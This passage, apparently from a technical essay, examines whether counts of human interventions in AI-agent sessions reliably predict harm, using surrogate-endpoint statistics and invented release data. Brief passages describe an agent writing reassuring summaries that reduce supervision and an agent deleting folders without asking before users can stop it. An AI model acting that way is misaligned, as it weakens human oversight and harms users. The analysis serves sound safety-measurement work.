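A proportion of −90% can't be read as a share of anything. It is negative because harm rose even though the drop in interventions suggested it had fallen. Its size is also hard to interpret. If harm in sessions without an intervention had risen to 0.3% instead of 0.4%, there would have been 38.5 harms in total, and the proportion would be −9/0.5, or −1,800%. The count would look twenty times worse because the releases were almost equally safe. If they were exactly equally safe, the proportion would be undefined.

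A proportion explained of 1 can be just as misleading. Suppose the new release raises the harm rate to 3.9% in its 500 sessions with an intervention and lowers it to 0.1% in the other 9,500. The total is 19.5 + 9.5 = 29 harms, the same number expected from the old rates. The proportion explained is therefore 1, even though the fourth criterion fails in both groups, because the two errors cancel in the total.

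The result also depends on which release's mix of sessions the adjustment uses. The calculation above uses the new release's mix. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* gives a version that weights the remaining effect by the control group's mix, which here is the old release's. That changes −0.9 only slightly, to −0.8, but it changes the perfect score of 1 to 2.1. Reporting the predicted and actual harms, 29 and 48, is clearer than reporting their relationship as a proportion.

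### Why a non-significant test isn't proof

In the cholesterol trial, the drug's remaining effect after adjustment was not statistically significant ($p = 0.3$). Freedman and colleagues call it a "rather weak statement" that the data are consistent with the fourth criterion, which requires the drug to have no effect beyond its effect on cholesterol. The 95% interval for the proportion of the drug's effect explained by cholesterol ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so cholesterol might have explained hardly any of it.

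A small study usually misses a real difference. In the agent experiment, harm in sessions without an intervention doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, with a 95% interval for the increase of about 0.04 to 0.36 percentage points, and a test rejects the criterion at roughly $p = 0.01$. With a tenth as many sessions, there would be about 2 harms against 4, which no reasonable test could distinguish from chance. The team might then announce that the count had passed, even though the new release was as dangerous as in the full experiment. Even with 10,000 sessions per arm, a standard test would miss a true doubling of this size about three times in ten.

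Freedman and colleagues recommend looking for a treatment effect at least four times its standard error before expecting strong evidence for a surrogate. They calculate that if the effect is only twice its standard error, a surrogate that truly explains all of it has at most a 39% chance of being shown to explain even half. At four times, the chance can reach 92%. The change from 38 harms to 48 is only 1.1 times its standard error, and the team would need about 137,000 sessions in each arm to reach four times.

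A team should therefore decide in advance how large a rise in harm it could accept, then check whether the interval excludes a rise that large. In the example, the new release does more harm than the old one if the rate in sessions without an intervention exceeds 0.29%, because 10 + 9,500 × 0.0029 is about 38. If a test finds "no significant difference" but the interval doesn't exclude 0.29%, the team can't conclude that harm fell along with interventions.

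### Confounding by task difficulty

Randomisation makes the two arms comparable, but not the sessions with and without an intervention. People intervene after the session starts, partly because of what the task is like. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains that a surrogate and an outcome can therefore share a cause even in a randomised trial, and that Prentice's method ignores this.

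Task difficulty is the obvious shared cause of interventions and harm for agents. Suppose that each arm has 10,000 sessions, of which 2,000 are hard tasks with a harm rate of 1% and 8,000 are easy tasks with a harm rate of 0.1%. Users intervene only because the agent is slow, so their interventions neither prevent harm nor respond to danger. Under the old release, they intervene in 40% of hard sessions and 5% of easy ones. A new release makes the agent faster and halves both intervention rates.

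| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an intervention | 1,200 | 600 |
| Harm rate in those sessions | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| Harm rate in the other sessions | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| Total harms expected | 28 | 28 |

Harm is about three times as common in sessions with an intervention, entirely because hard tasks make both more likely. Based on the old rates, harms should fall from 28 to 25, but they stay at 28. The fourth criterion fails only slightly (0.22% against 0.25%), and an experiment of this size would almost certainly miss the failure. The count would then seem to pass every test of association despite having no connection to safety.

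Task difficulty can also make a release look worse than it is. If the new release had removed only the interventions in easy sessions, the harm rate in sessions with an intervention would have risen from 0.7% to 1%, even though no task had become more dangerous, because only hard tasks would be left in that group.

The team can grade each task's difficulty and compare sessions of similar difficulty. It should base the grades on the user's request and the state of the files before the agent starts, because the number of steps or errors during the session depends on the release. In this example, comparing hard sessions only with other hard sessions would remove the false association completely. In practice, some shared causes won't be in the request. For example, a tired user may write vague instructions and also fail to notice a mistake.

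### Grouping sessions by what would have happened

Principal stratification groups sessions by what the surrogate would have been under each treatment. The treatment can't change which group a session belongs to, so comparing treatments within a group avoids comparing sessions that differ in unknown ways. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2015) describes the four groups that result when the surrogate is either yes or no. For agents, these are sessions that would have had an intervention under both releases, only the old one, only the new one, or neither.

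Within each group, the team would compare harm under the two releases. Causal necessity requires that the choice of release not affect average harm in sessions where it does not affect whether somebody intervenes. Causal sufficiency requires that the choice affect harm in sessions where it changes whether somebody intervenes.

Nobody can observe the groups directly, because each session runs under only one release. If a user intervened under the old release, we don't know whether someone would have intervened under the new one. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this missing information as fundamentally unidentifiable, so collecting more sessions wouldn't reveal it.

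Analysts often assume monotonicity, which here means that the new release never prompts an intervention that the old one would have avoided. Under this assumption, the experiment at the start of this section has 500 sessions with an intervention under both releases, 500 under the old release only, and 9,000 under neither. But the assumption doesn't show where among these groups the extra harm occurred. Both of the explanations below fit the data if the 20 harms in sessions with an intervention under the old release are split evenly between the first two groups.

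| Sessions in which someone would intervene | Number | Harms, old release | Harms, new release: people miss more | Harms, new release: hidden mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under both releases | 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Under the old release only | 500 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Under neither release | 9,000 | 18 | 18 | 37 |
| Total | 10,000 | 38 | 48 | 48 |

In the first explanation, the agent is as dangerous as before, but people no longer intervene in 500 sessions, perhaps because the new release writes more reassuring summaries, and harm in those sessions doubles. Fixing this requires better supervision. In the second, the agent does better in those 500 sessions but makes a new kind of mistake in sessions where nobody would have intervened anyway, so the agent itself needs to improve.

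The first explanation also satisfies causal necessity and causal sufficiency. Harm changes only in the sessions where the release changes whether somebody intervenes. The intervention count is therefore a good surrogate by these standards, even though harm rises as the count falls, the opposite of what the team assumed, because the interventions were preventing harm.

Monotonicity is doubtful for agents, since a new model usually makes some new mistakes. If it fails, up to 500 sessions could have an intervention under the new release only, and the sizes of the other groups become uncertain too. Jiang and colleagues found the assumption untenable in their data from ten colon cancer trials. They used differences between the trials to estimate effects in each group without assuming monotonicity, and concluded that three-year survival without the cancer returning was a valid surrogate for five-year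 survival.

The method needs at least two trials with monotonicity and three without it, all comparing the same treatments. A company could compare the same two releases in several offices with different kinds of work. It would also have to assume that sessions in the same group have the same risk of harm in every office, which is hard to believe if some offices have backups and others don't.

### Replaying the same task under both releases

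Engineers can't run one session under both releases, but they can replay it by giving each release the same request and identical copies of the files. The work on principal stratification concerns patients, so applying it to replayed agents is an inference, not an established method. Replays should still help with part of the problem.

Replays could help decide between the two explanations for the extra harm. Engineers could run both releases on the same random sample of tasks, without supervision, in an isolated copy of the system. If both releases attempt harmful actions equally often, people are probably catching fewer of them under the new release. If the new release attempts more, especially if the extra attempts are hard to see, the extra harm probably comes from the agent.

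Choosing only tasks that went wrong would bias this test. The 38 sessions in which the new release did harm without an intervention went wrong partly by bad luck. If engineers replayed those tasks only under the old release, the old release would look safer even if the two were identical. They should run both releases several times on each task and ignore the original outcomes.

Repeated runs are necessary because an agent may act differently each time. Suppose a task leads to an intervention in 30% of runs under the old release and 10% under the new one. Runs of the two releases have no natural pairing, so the share of occasions on which both would have led to an intervention could be anything from 0 to 10%. Engineers can still group tasks by how likely an intervention is under each release, which is less precise than principal stratification but may be enough to locate the harm.

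Repeating a test with the same person is harder than rerunning the agent, because someone who has watched the old release delete the wrong folder will look for that mistake in the new one. The team can instead randomly assign each person to one version and compare the average number of interventions. This shows how often people like these would intervene under each version, but not what any particular user would have done.

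A replayed session also diverges from the original as soon as the agent acts differently. If the new release asks a question that the old one didn't, the recording contains no answer. Engineers can simulate the user, but then the interventions depend on how realistic the simulated user is. Replays are therefore most convincing for short tasks that the user fully specifies at the start.

### Conditions that exclude the surrogate paradox

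The opening experiment is an example of the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude it. With 0 for the old release and 1 for the new one, they become:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=1, Z=0) \ge P(Y=1 \mid S=0, Z=0)$$

$$P(S=1 \mid Z=1) \le P(S=1 \mid Z=0)$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, Z=1) \le P(Y=1 \mid S=s, Z=0) \quad \text{for } s = 0 \text{ and } 1$$

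In words, the conditions are that sessions with an intervention have at least as much harm as those without, that the new release doesn't increase the share of sessions with an intervention, and that it doesn't increase harm in either group. The first condition applies here only to the old release, which is enough according to a similar criterion by Wu and colleagues, described in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017).

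The third condition implies that the new release causes no more harm than the old rates would predict for its mix of sessions (29 in the example). The first two conditions imply that this prediction is no higher than the harm under the old release (38). The example violates the third condition because the harm rate in sessions without an intervention rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, so the proof does not rule out a total above 38.

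Intervention counts could easily meet the second condition, and a team can check this from its logs. The first condition is less certain to hold because interventions prevent harm. If people usually intervene in dangerous sessions and usually succeed, sessions with an intervention may end up with less harm than the rest. Under releases A and C, sessions with an intervention have no harm at all. The first condition is therefore more likely to hold when supervisors are bad at stopping harm, or when they stop only one of several mistakes in a session.

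The third condition is the least plausible. It fails if users become less attentive, if the agent's mistakes become harder to see, or if the software stops prompting users about some dangerous actions, unless another change offsets the effect. It might hold for a release that fixes one known mistake and doesn't change the interface, users or tasks. But teams usually want to use intervention counts for bigger changes.

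*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that test for the same danger without formulas. Might the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome? Might the people whose surrogate improves with treatment be different from the people whose outcome is affected by the surrogate? One can be more confident in the surrogate only if the answer to all three is "probably not".

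For a typical agent release, the answer to each question is closer to "probably". The count would leave out new mistakes that users can't see, and task difficulty affects both interventions and harm. On the third question, a release might lead office workers to make many fewer corrections to their slides, while the serious harm happens to engineers who work on live databases.

Failing the conditions doesn't prove that harm has increased. If the harm rate in sessions without an intervention had risen only to 0.25%, the third condition would still fail, but the new release would cause about 34 harms instead of 38. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) states that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

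Passing these tests doesn't protect every user either. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and the treatment helps on average. The treatment still harms 23.5% of people, even though the central Prentice criterion holds exactly. A release could reduce total harm while regularly destroying the files of customers with an unusual setup, so the team should also look at harm separately for each kind of customer.

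The biggest practical difficulty is that checking the third condition requires harm data for the new release, and a team that has those data can compare total harm directly without the count. Checking the conditions saves work only if the team does it in one experiment and then relies on the count for later releases. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* argues that an earlier check protects against the paradox only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same in the later study, and that this is unlikely. One experiment can't show whether the relationship is stable, because it includes only one change of release, and estimating a trial-level association requires many.

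## Testing the count across many releases

A company that runs an experiment for every release can measure each release's effect on interventions and on harm, then check how well the first effect has predicted the second across releases. Medical statisticians do this with collections of drug trials. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that Prentice's strict definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates, and describes comparing effects in this way as the more widely studied alternative.

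### One pair of effects per release

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) set out the standard method in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. They estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in each trial. They then fit a line through the points, one per trial, to predict the effect on the true endpoint from the effect on the surrogate.

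For agents, a convenient measure of effect is the log rate ratio, the logarithm of the new release's rate divided by the old release's rate. It is zero if nothing changes, and a halving and a doubling are equal and opposite. Let $x_i$ be the log rate ratio for interventions in release $i$ and $y_i$ the one for harm. In the invented experiment where interventions fell from 1,000 to 500 and harms rose from 38 to 48, $x = \ln(500/1000) = -0.69$ and $y = \ln(48/38) = 0.23$. The line through many such points is

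$$y_i = a + b\,x_i + e_i$$

The intercept $a$ is the expected effect on harm when interventions don't change, and it should be close to zero. The slope $b$ converts a change in interventions into an expected change in harm. The trial-level R-squared, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the effects on harm that the line explains. The prediction interval is the range in which the next release's effect on harm should fall, given its effect on interventions. The interval would have some width even if the company knew the line exactly, because single releases scatter around the line by $e_i$.

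Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials that compared two drug combinations for advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer grew, and the true endpoint was survival. Four trials are too few to fit a line, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. The trial-level R-squared was 0.94, and they concluded that the surrogate was good enough to use. But none of the effects on survival that they predicted for eight of the units differed significantly from zero. Most of these units were small, so the estimates of the treatment's effect on the surrogate were also uncertain.

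Their other example was a trial in macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys eyesight. The surrogate was the change in vision after six months, and the true endpoint was the same measurement after a year. Across 36 hospitals the R-squared was 0.69, which they judged too low. So a surrogate can be very close to the true endpoint and still predict effects on it poorly.

A company with few releases could likewise use its customers' offices as units. But all the offices would be testing the same release, so a strong link might not hold for the next one. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, recommend using trials of several different treatments for this reason. They had earlier analysed two trials of a single drug for advanced colorectal cancer, with hospitals as units, and found a very poor correlation between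 the effects. Ten trials of various treatments later gave a correlation of 0.99.

A single experiment gives only the ratio of the two effects. Between Waymo's first two reporting periods, its disengagements per mile fell by 76% and its crash rate fell by about a quarter, so the ratio of the log changes is about 0.19. If that ratio held, halving disengagements would cut crashes by 12%. This prediction assumes a straight line through zero and a single point, and one point isn't enough to estimate how far the next might be from the line.

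Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues call a surrogate valid only if it also has a strong individual-level association with the true endpoint. That association can't replace the trial-level one. In a set of colorectal cancer trials, patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but the treatments' effects on shrinkage were very poorly correlated with their effects on survival. It is less clear whether the individual-level association is needed as well, and the colorectal paper calls the relative importance of the two unresolved. For agents, there is a good reason not to require it, because a successful intervention prevents the harm in the same session where it happens.

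### What health agencies accept

Agencies that decide whether a new treatment is worth paying for often have to rely on a surrogate. *Informed decision-making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) cites a survey of 73 such agencies, of which 29 had guidance that mentioned surrogates. Only Germany's IQWiG set numerical cut-offs. IQWiG's *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) looks at the correlation between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the final outcome. The lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.85, which corresponds to an R-squared of 0.72. According to Weir and Taylor, IQWiG rejects a surrogate if a reliable study finds a correlation of 0.7 or less.

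Britain's NICE sets no cut-off. It asks for evidence from more than one trial and for estimates of a treatment's value to include the uncertainty about the surrogate. Australia's agency asks for the intercept, the slope and the R-squared. NICE's *International collaboration provides new guidance on the use of surrogate endpoints* describes a joint effort by agencies in several countries to bring together fragmented guidance.

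The German cut-off is hard to meet with few trials. With ten trials, the observed correlation must be about 0.96 for the lower limit to reach 0.85, and a surrogate whose true correlation is 0.95 would pass only about one time in three. With 50 trials, an observed correlation of 0.91 is enough.

A pass can also depend on a single trial. Across the ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with 3,089 patients, the correlation was 0.99 and its lower limit was 0.94, well above the cut-off. Without one trial of 150 patients, in which the treatment worked extremely well, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the lower limit to 0.44. Buyse and colleagues found nothing wrong with that trial, so they kept it. An agent developer could easily be in the same position if one release fixed a serious bug and cut both interventions and harm by 80%.

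*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) summarises why Gail and colleagues object to any cut-off. Perfect prediction requires an R-squared of 1, which never happens in practice, and it isn't clear how far below 1 is acceptable. An imperfect surrogate also leaves some error in the prediction no matter how many patients the new trial has, whereas a trial that measures the true endpoint can reduce its error as far as the budget allows.

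*Adapting Health Technology Assessment agency standards for surrogate outcomes* (2024) argues that the agencies' standards are impractical for trials in early-stage cancer, most of which use only unvalidated surrogates. Drug regulators have often accepted much weaker evidence than these standards require. Weir and Taylor cite a review of the FDA's surrogate-based cancer approvals, in which 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality and only 5% had a correlation that was consistently 0.85 or higher.

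No cut-off from medicine applies directly to agents. A company that keeps its supervisors in place can accept a weaker correlation between the count and harm than one that is about to remove them. A cut-off on the correlation also ignores how much the new release changed the count, which matters because a large fall is better evidence that harm fell than a small one.

### How far interventions must fall

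*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure that accounts for the size of the change. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can predict a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. IQWiG accepts it as a fallback when the correlation doesn't meet the cut-off.

For an agent, the threshold is the fall in interventions at which the whole prediction interval for harm lies at or below zero. If $w$ is half the width of the interval, the upper end is $a + bx + w$, which equals zero when

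$$x^{*} = -\frac{a + w}{b}$$

Suppose past releases give an intercept of 0, a slope of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.30. Then $x^{*} = -0.30/0.5 = -0.60$. Since $e^{-0.60} \approx 0.55$, interventions must fall by at least 45% before the company can predict less harm.

| Fall in interventions | Log rate ratio | Predicted change in harm | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.22 | −11% | −34% to +21% |
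| 45% | −0.60 | −26% | −45% to 0% |
| 60% | −0.92 | −37% | −53% to −15% |

Most teams would be pleased with a 20% fall in interventions, but here it is compatible with a fifth more harm. (The interval also gets somewhat wider for releases unlike the earlier ones, which the table ignores.)

The threshold is sensitive to the intercept. If harm tends to rise by about 10% when interventions stay the same, perhaps because each release does more work per session, the intercept is about 0.10 and interventions have to fall by 55% to reach the threshold.

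The calculation also treats the fall as known exactly. To allow for error, the company should require the whole confidence interval for the fall to be beyond the threshold, as Buyse and colleagues recommend in the colorectal paper. If the old release had 300 interventions, the new one would need at most 134 in the same number of sessions, instead of 165. That limit assumes interventions are independent. One annoyed user can produce several, so the real requirement is probably stricter.

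Some medical surrogates have much lower thresholds. In ten trials of early colorectal cancer, with 10,255 patients, the surrogate was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. The slope was 0.97, and a 7% reduction in the rate of these events was enough to predict longer survival. In advanced colorectal cancer, the threshold was a 14% reduction in the rate of progression or death, or 23% with the influential trial excluded.

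Anyone using a threshold also assumes that the next treatment will behave like the earlier ones. Buyse and colleagues warned that their threshold came from chemotherapy trials and might not hold for newer drugs that work differently.

### A rule for shipping, testing or dropping a change

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, Spotify, October 2026) applies these methods to AI products. It covers offline evaluations, in which a team runs a changed system on a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers before any user sees the system. The true endpoint is what users do in an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live traffic. The paper does not study intervention counts. However, its main example is a customer-support agent, and the outcome counts a hand-over to a human against the agent, so one kind of escalation is part of the true endpoint.

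Schultzberg proves that validity within experiments and validity across experiments are independent, in that neither implies the other. A hypothetical series of changes, each raising the evaluation score by 1 or 2 points, illustrates the first half of the proof. Within each experiment, the whole effect on the outcome passes through the score, as the central Prentice criterion requires. But the effect of a point on the outcome differs between changes, so that the outcome rises by exactly one unit for half of them and falls by exactly one unit for the other half. A team therefore cannot tell from the rise in the score whether the outcome improved.

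In the second half, every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, so the effect on one perfectly predicts the effect on the other. Within an experiment, however, the score is only a noisy sign of the change and doesn't fully account for the outcome, so the Prentice criterion fails every time. The invented releases A and C were similar, in that the intervention count and harm both halved but the criterion failed.

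To decide whether to release a change, a team needs to know how likely the change is to make the outcome worse, given its effect on the surrogate. The team can learn this only from comparable past changes. Passing the tests within one experiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for this purpose.

Schultzberg turns that probability into a rule. The team ships a change without an A/B test if the probability that the outcome fails to improve is at most some limit, such as 10%. It drops the change if the probability that the outcome improves is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test in all other cases. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the first probability is

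$$P(\text{no improvement} \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{v}}\right), \qquad m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}\,(x-\mu_S)$$

Here $x$ is the measured effect on the score, $m(x)$ is the predicted effect on the outcome, and $v$ is the variance of the outcome effect around that prediction. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, $\Omega_{SS}$ is the variance of the true score effects, $\Omega_{SY}$ is their covariance with the outcome effects, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard error of the new measurement. A noisier measurement has a larger $\sigma_S$, which pulls the prediction towards $\mu_Y$.

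In the customer-support example, the surrogate is fairly good, with a true R-squared of 0.6, and the limit is 10%. The team ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points, drops those that lower it by at least 3.02, and runs an A/B test on the rest. This lets the team ship 14% of changes and drop 6% without a test, but the other 80% still need one. With an R-squared of 0.3, the team could ship fewer than 3% of changes without a test.

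The upper end of a 95% prediction interval corresponds to a 2.5% chance of more harm, but a company can choose a different limit on risk. If the company in the earlier example accepted a 10% chance, interventions would have to fall by only 32% instead of 45%. Accepting the higher chance may be a bad choice for serious harm, because the rule limits how often harm increases but not the size of the increase.

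The rule also depends on the past changes being alike. Schultzberg simulated a team that unknowingly drew one change in five from a second group, where the score predicted the outcome less well. The overall R-squared came out about right, but 26% of the changes shipped under the rule failed to improve the outcome, although the team had set the limit at 10%.

### Correcting for noise

Random error in either effect makes the link look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's formula for the R-squared that a team will see, on average, with a large number of past changes is

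$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2_{\text{true}}$$

Each $\kappa$ is a reliability, the share of the variance in the measured effects that comes from the true effects. In the customer-support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R-squared of 0.6 therefore appears as $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, low enough that someone who plotted the measured effects would probably reject a useful surrogate.

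Every experiment has a standard error, so the team knows roughly how large the errors are. In principle, it can correct for them by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of each measured effect, which brings the two variances back from 5 to 4 and from 0.18 to 0.09. If the errors in the two effects are unrelated, they don't change the covariance, whose square here is 0.216. The R-squared then rises from $0.216/(5 \times 0.18) = 0.24$ to $0.216/(4 \times 0.09) = 0.6$.

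The corrected figure is right on average but can be far from the true value in any one case. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the typical error was 0.17. A rule built on such estimates can also exceed its limit. When Schultzberg set the limit at 5%, the rule allowed too many bad changes to ship in 20% of simulated histories with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400.

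Intervention counts are likely to violate the assumption that the errors are unrelated, because a company would normally count interventions and harms in the same sessions. If one arm happens to get more difficult tasks, both counts go up together by chance, and the corrected estimate includes this chance link as if it were real. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raised the estimated R-squared from 0.6 to 0.98. One solution is to count interventions in one random part of the sessions and harms in the rest. Interventions are much more common than harms, so a tenth of the sessions might be enough to count them.

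The record of past experiments can be biased too. If a company never runs an experiment on a release that did badly in an early trial, its records contain only the releases that passed. Schultzberg shows that the correction can then subtract more noise than the remaining data contain and return an R-squared of 1 when the true value is 0.6.

A language model that grades the sessions may add its own error. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the grader is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, so a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more answers makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. Similarly, a grader that overlooked the new release's harms would make that release look safer than it is.

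### Headlines and agents

Schultzberg tested the whole procedure on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. Schultzberg removed experiments with faulty randomisation or too few readers and kept one comparison from each remaining experiment, which left 183 headline changes. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many readers clicked.

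The corrected R-squared was only 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low value, since the reliabilities were 0.93 for the scores and 0.74 for the clicks. At a 10% limit, a headline could ship without a test only if its score rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes had to go to an A/B test under the rule.

This example is weak evidence about evaluations in general, because Schultzberg chose it partly for the mismatch between how clear a headline is and how many clicks it attracts. It does show that the rule holds everything back when the surrogate has little connection with the outcome, which is what a safety team would want.

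No published study appears to have compared intervention counts with harm across releases of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent list the intervention rate as a measure of safety but cite no such comparison. Yan recorded how often the software prompted people and how much overreach they blocked, but treated the prompts as a burden on users, not a possible sign of harm. Yan's three ways of giving permission would in any case provide only two comparisons with a baseline, which are too few to judge how well a line fits.

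### How much harm data validation needs

The lack of such a test isn't surprising, given how many harms it would require. If harms are independent and each arm of an experiment has 30 of them, the standard error of the log rate ratio is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{30}} \approx 0.26$$

The error variance is the square of this, about 0.067. Suppose the true effects on harm have a variance of 0.04, which means about two thirds of releases change harm by a fifth or less in either direction. The reliability is then $0.04/(0.04+0.067) \approx 0.375$. Even if the count predicted harm perfectly and the company measured interventions without error, the observed R-squared would be about 0.375. A true R-squared of 0.6 would appear as 0.23.

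If one session in 100,000 causes harm, observing 30 harms in each of two arms requires 6 million sessions per release. Twenty releases would require 120 million sessions and produce 1,200 harms. If the true R-squared were 0.6 (a correlation of 0.77), the 95% interval for the corrected correlation would run from about 0.07 to above 1, so the company would learn almost nothing. With 200 releases, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.59 to 0.94, which still wouldn't meet the German cut-off. A company that released a new version every week would need almost four years to reach 200 releases, and the link between the count and harm would have to stay the same throughout.

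So a company can validate the count only with harm data, and it wanted a surrogate because that data is scarce. Collecting enough of it once might still be worthwhile, because a validated count would greatly reduce the data needed afterwards. A prediction interval with a half-width of 0.30 is as precise as a direct comparison with about 85 harms per arm, which would take 17 million sessions at the same harm rate.

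But few releases would benefit. With a slope of 0.5, a half-width of 0.30 and a variance of 0.04 in the true effects on harm, the R-squared is about 0.41. If the average release leaves interventions unchanged, only about one release in a hundred would cut them by the required 45%. The rest would still require measuring harm directly or deciding without that measurement.

A company can at least keep its data. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) proves that enough experiments can reveal how the true effects are related, even if each experiment is very noisy. An experiment with five harms per arm provides little information about its own release but still adds to the series. Manyara and colleagues similarly advise researchers who use a surrogate as their main outcome to consider recording the true endpoint too, so that others can test the surrogate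 later.

### Pooling across companies and counting milder harms

Ten companies with 20 releases each could pool 200 releases much sooner than one company could produce them. They would first have to agree on what counts as a harm and what counts as an intervention. They would also have to share their logs, because public incident records lack the necessary details.

Differences between companies might also create a link that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose one company's releases usually reduce both interventions and harm, while another's usually increase both, but within each company the change in interventions is unrelated to the change in harm. A line fitted to all the releases would still slope steeply, only because the two companies differ. Schultzberg gives an example in which the R-squared is 0 in each of two groups and 0.81 in the two combined.

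Schultzberg therefore recommends deciding which releases belong together before looking at the results, and testing whether the slope is the same in each group. Similarly, in the medical ranking that Weir and Taylor describe, the best evidence for a surrogate comes from trials in the same disease, with the same class of treatment and the same kind of comparison. Wang and colleagues found that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company has set up the agent, not on the model alone. Two companies that run the same model with different permissions could therefore have different slopes.

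The other way to get more data is to count milder harms. If they are ten times as common as serious ones, each arm has 300 harms to count instead of 30, and the reliability rises from 0.375 to about 0.86. This assumes that releases differ as much in their effect on mild harm as in their effect on serious harm.

Mild harm is then a second surrogate. The company would use interventions to predict mild harm and mild harm to predict serious harm, and the errors accumulate. If each step has an R-squared of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the R-squared for the two steps together is 0.49. The second step can also fail even when the surrogate seems obviously right. Weir and Taylor note that non-fatal heart attacks can be an inadequate surrogate for death. For agents, a release that prevented many small file errors but leaked one more customer database would reduce both interventions and mild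 harm while increasing serious harm.

A company might do better by combining several signals, such as interruptions, rollbacks and security flaws found by a scanner. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, developed a way to learn such a combination from past data, and it predicted effects better than established methods in simulations and one real experiment. They warn that choosing the signals that best predict the outcome can go wrong if something else, such as task difficulty, affects both. Their method also assumes that the signals, together with what the researchers knew beforehand, capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. That assumption wouldn't hold if a release added a kind of mistake that none of the signals picks up.

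## Keeping the count honest after it is adopted

An intervention count may predict harm well until people have a reason to lower it, such as a staff bonus or permission to ship a release without further tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

The simplest way for a company to lower the count is to give the agent easier tasks. Suppose users intervene in 10% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones. If half the tasks are hard, the overall rate is 5.5%, but if only one in ten is hard, it is 1.9%. The lower figure is accurate, and harm may also be lower while the tasks stay easy. But the figure is misleading if the company cites it as a reason to give the agent hard tasks.

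Managers can also discourage supervisors from stepping in, for example by paying them per finished task. Staff can log a rescue as a planned test. Developers can train the agent to ask less often. An agent that used to ask before deleting a folder, and now deletes it without asking, produces fewer escalations and possibly no interruptions either, because the user finds out too late to stop it.

### Complaints about disengagement reports

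Self-driving companies had a reason to keep their disengagements low because outsiders used the figures to compare them. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports a complaint by Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, that companies picked demonstration routes without cyclists or pedestrians and limited the manoeuvres their cars would attempt to avoid disengagements. The blogger brad (2019) argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* that the reports pushed companies towards conduct that might be unsafe.

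These are allegations, and in the passages that Jalopnik quotes, Vogt names no company and gives no figures. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, so it stood to gain if people stopped comparing its figures with those from quieter roads. The records show that Bosch and Cruise itself used doubtful "planned test" labels, but not whether either company chose them to look better. There seems to be no published case of an agent developer manipulating its intervention count, but few developers publish their counts.

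In the comments on the post, brad suggests making companies pay two or three times as much for a self-driving car's crash as a negligent human driver would pay for the same crash. Companies would then have a reason to reduce the harm itself. This could work for crashes, which are hard to hide, but it may work less well when an agent leaks a password and nobody traces the leak to it.

### Lowering the count without meaning to

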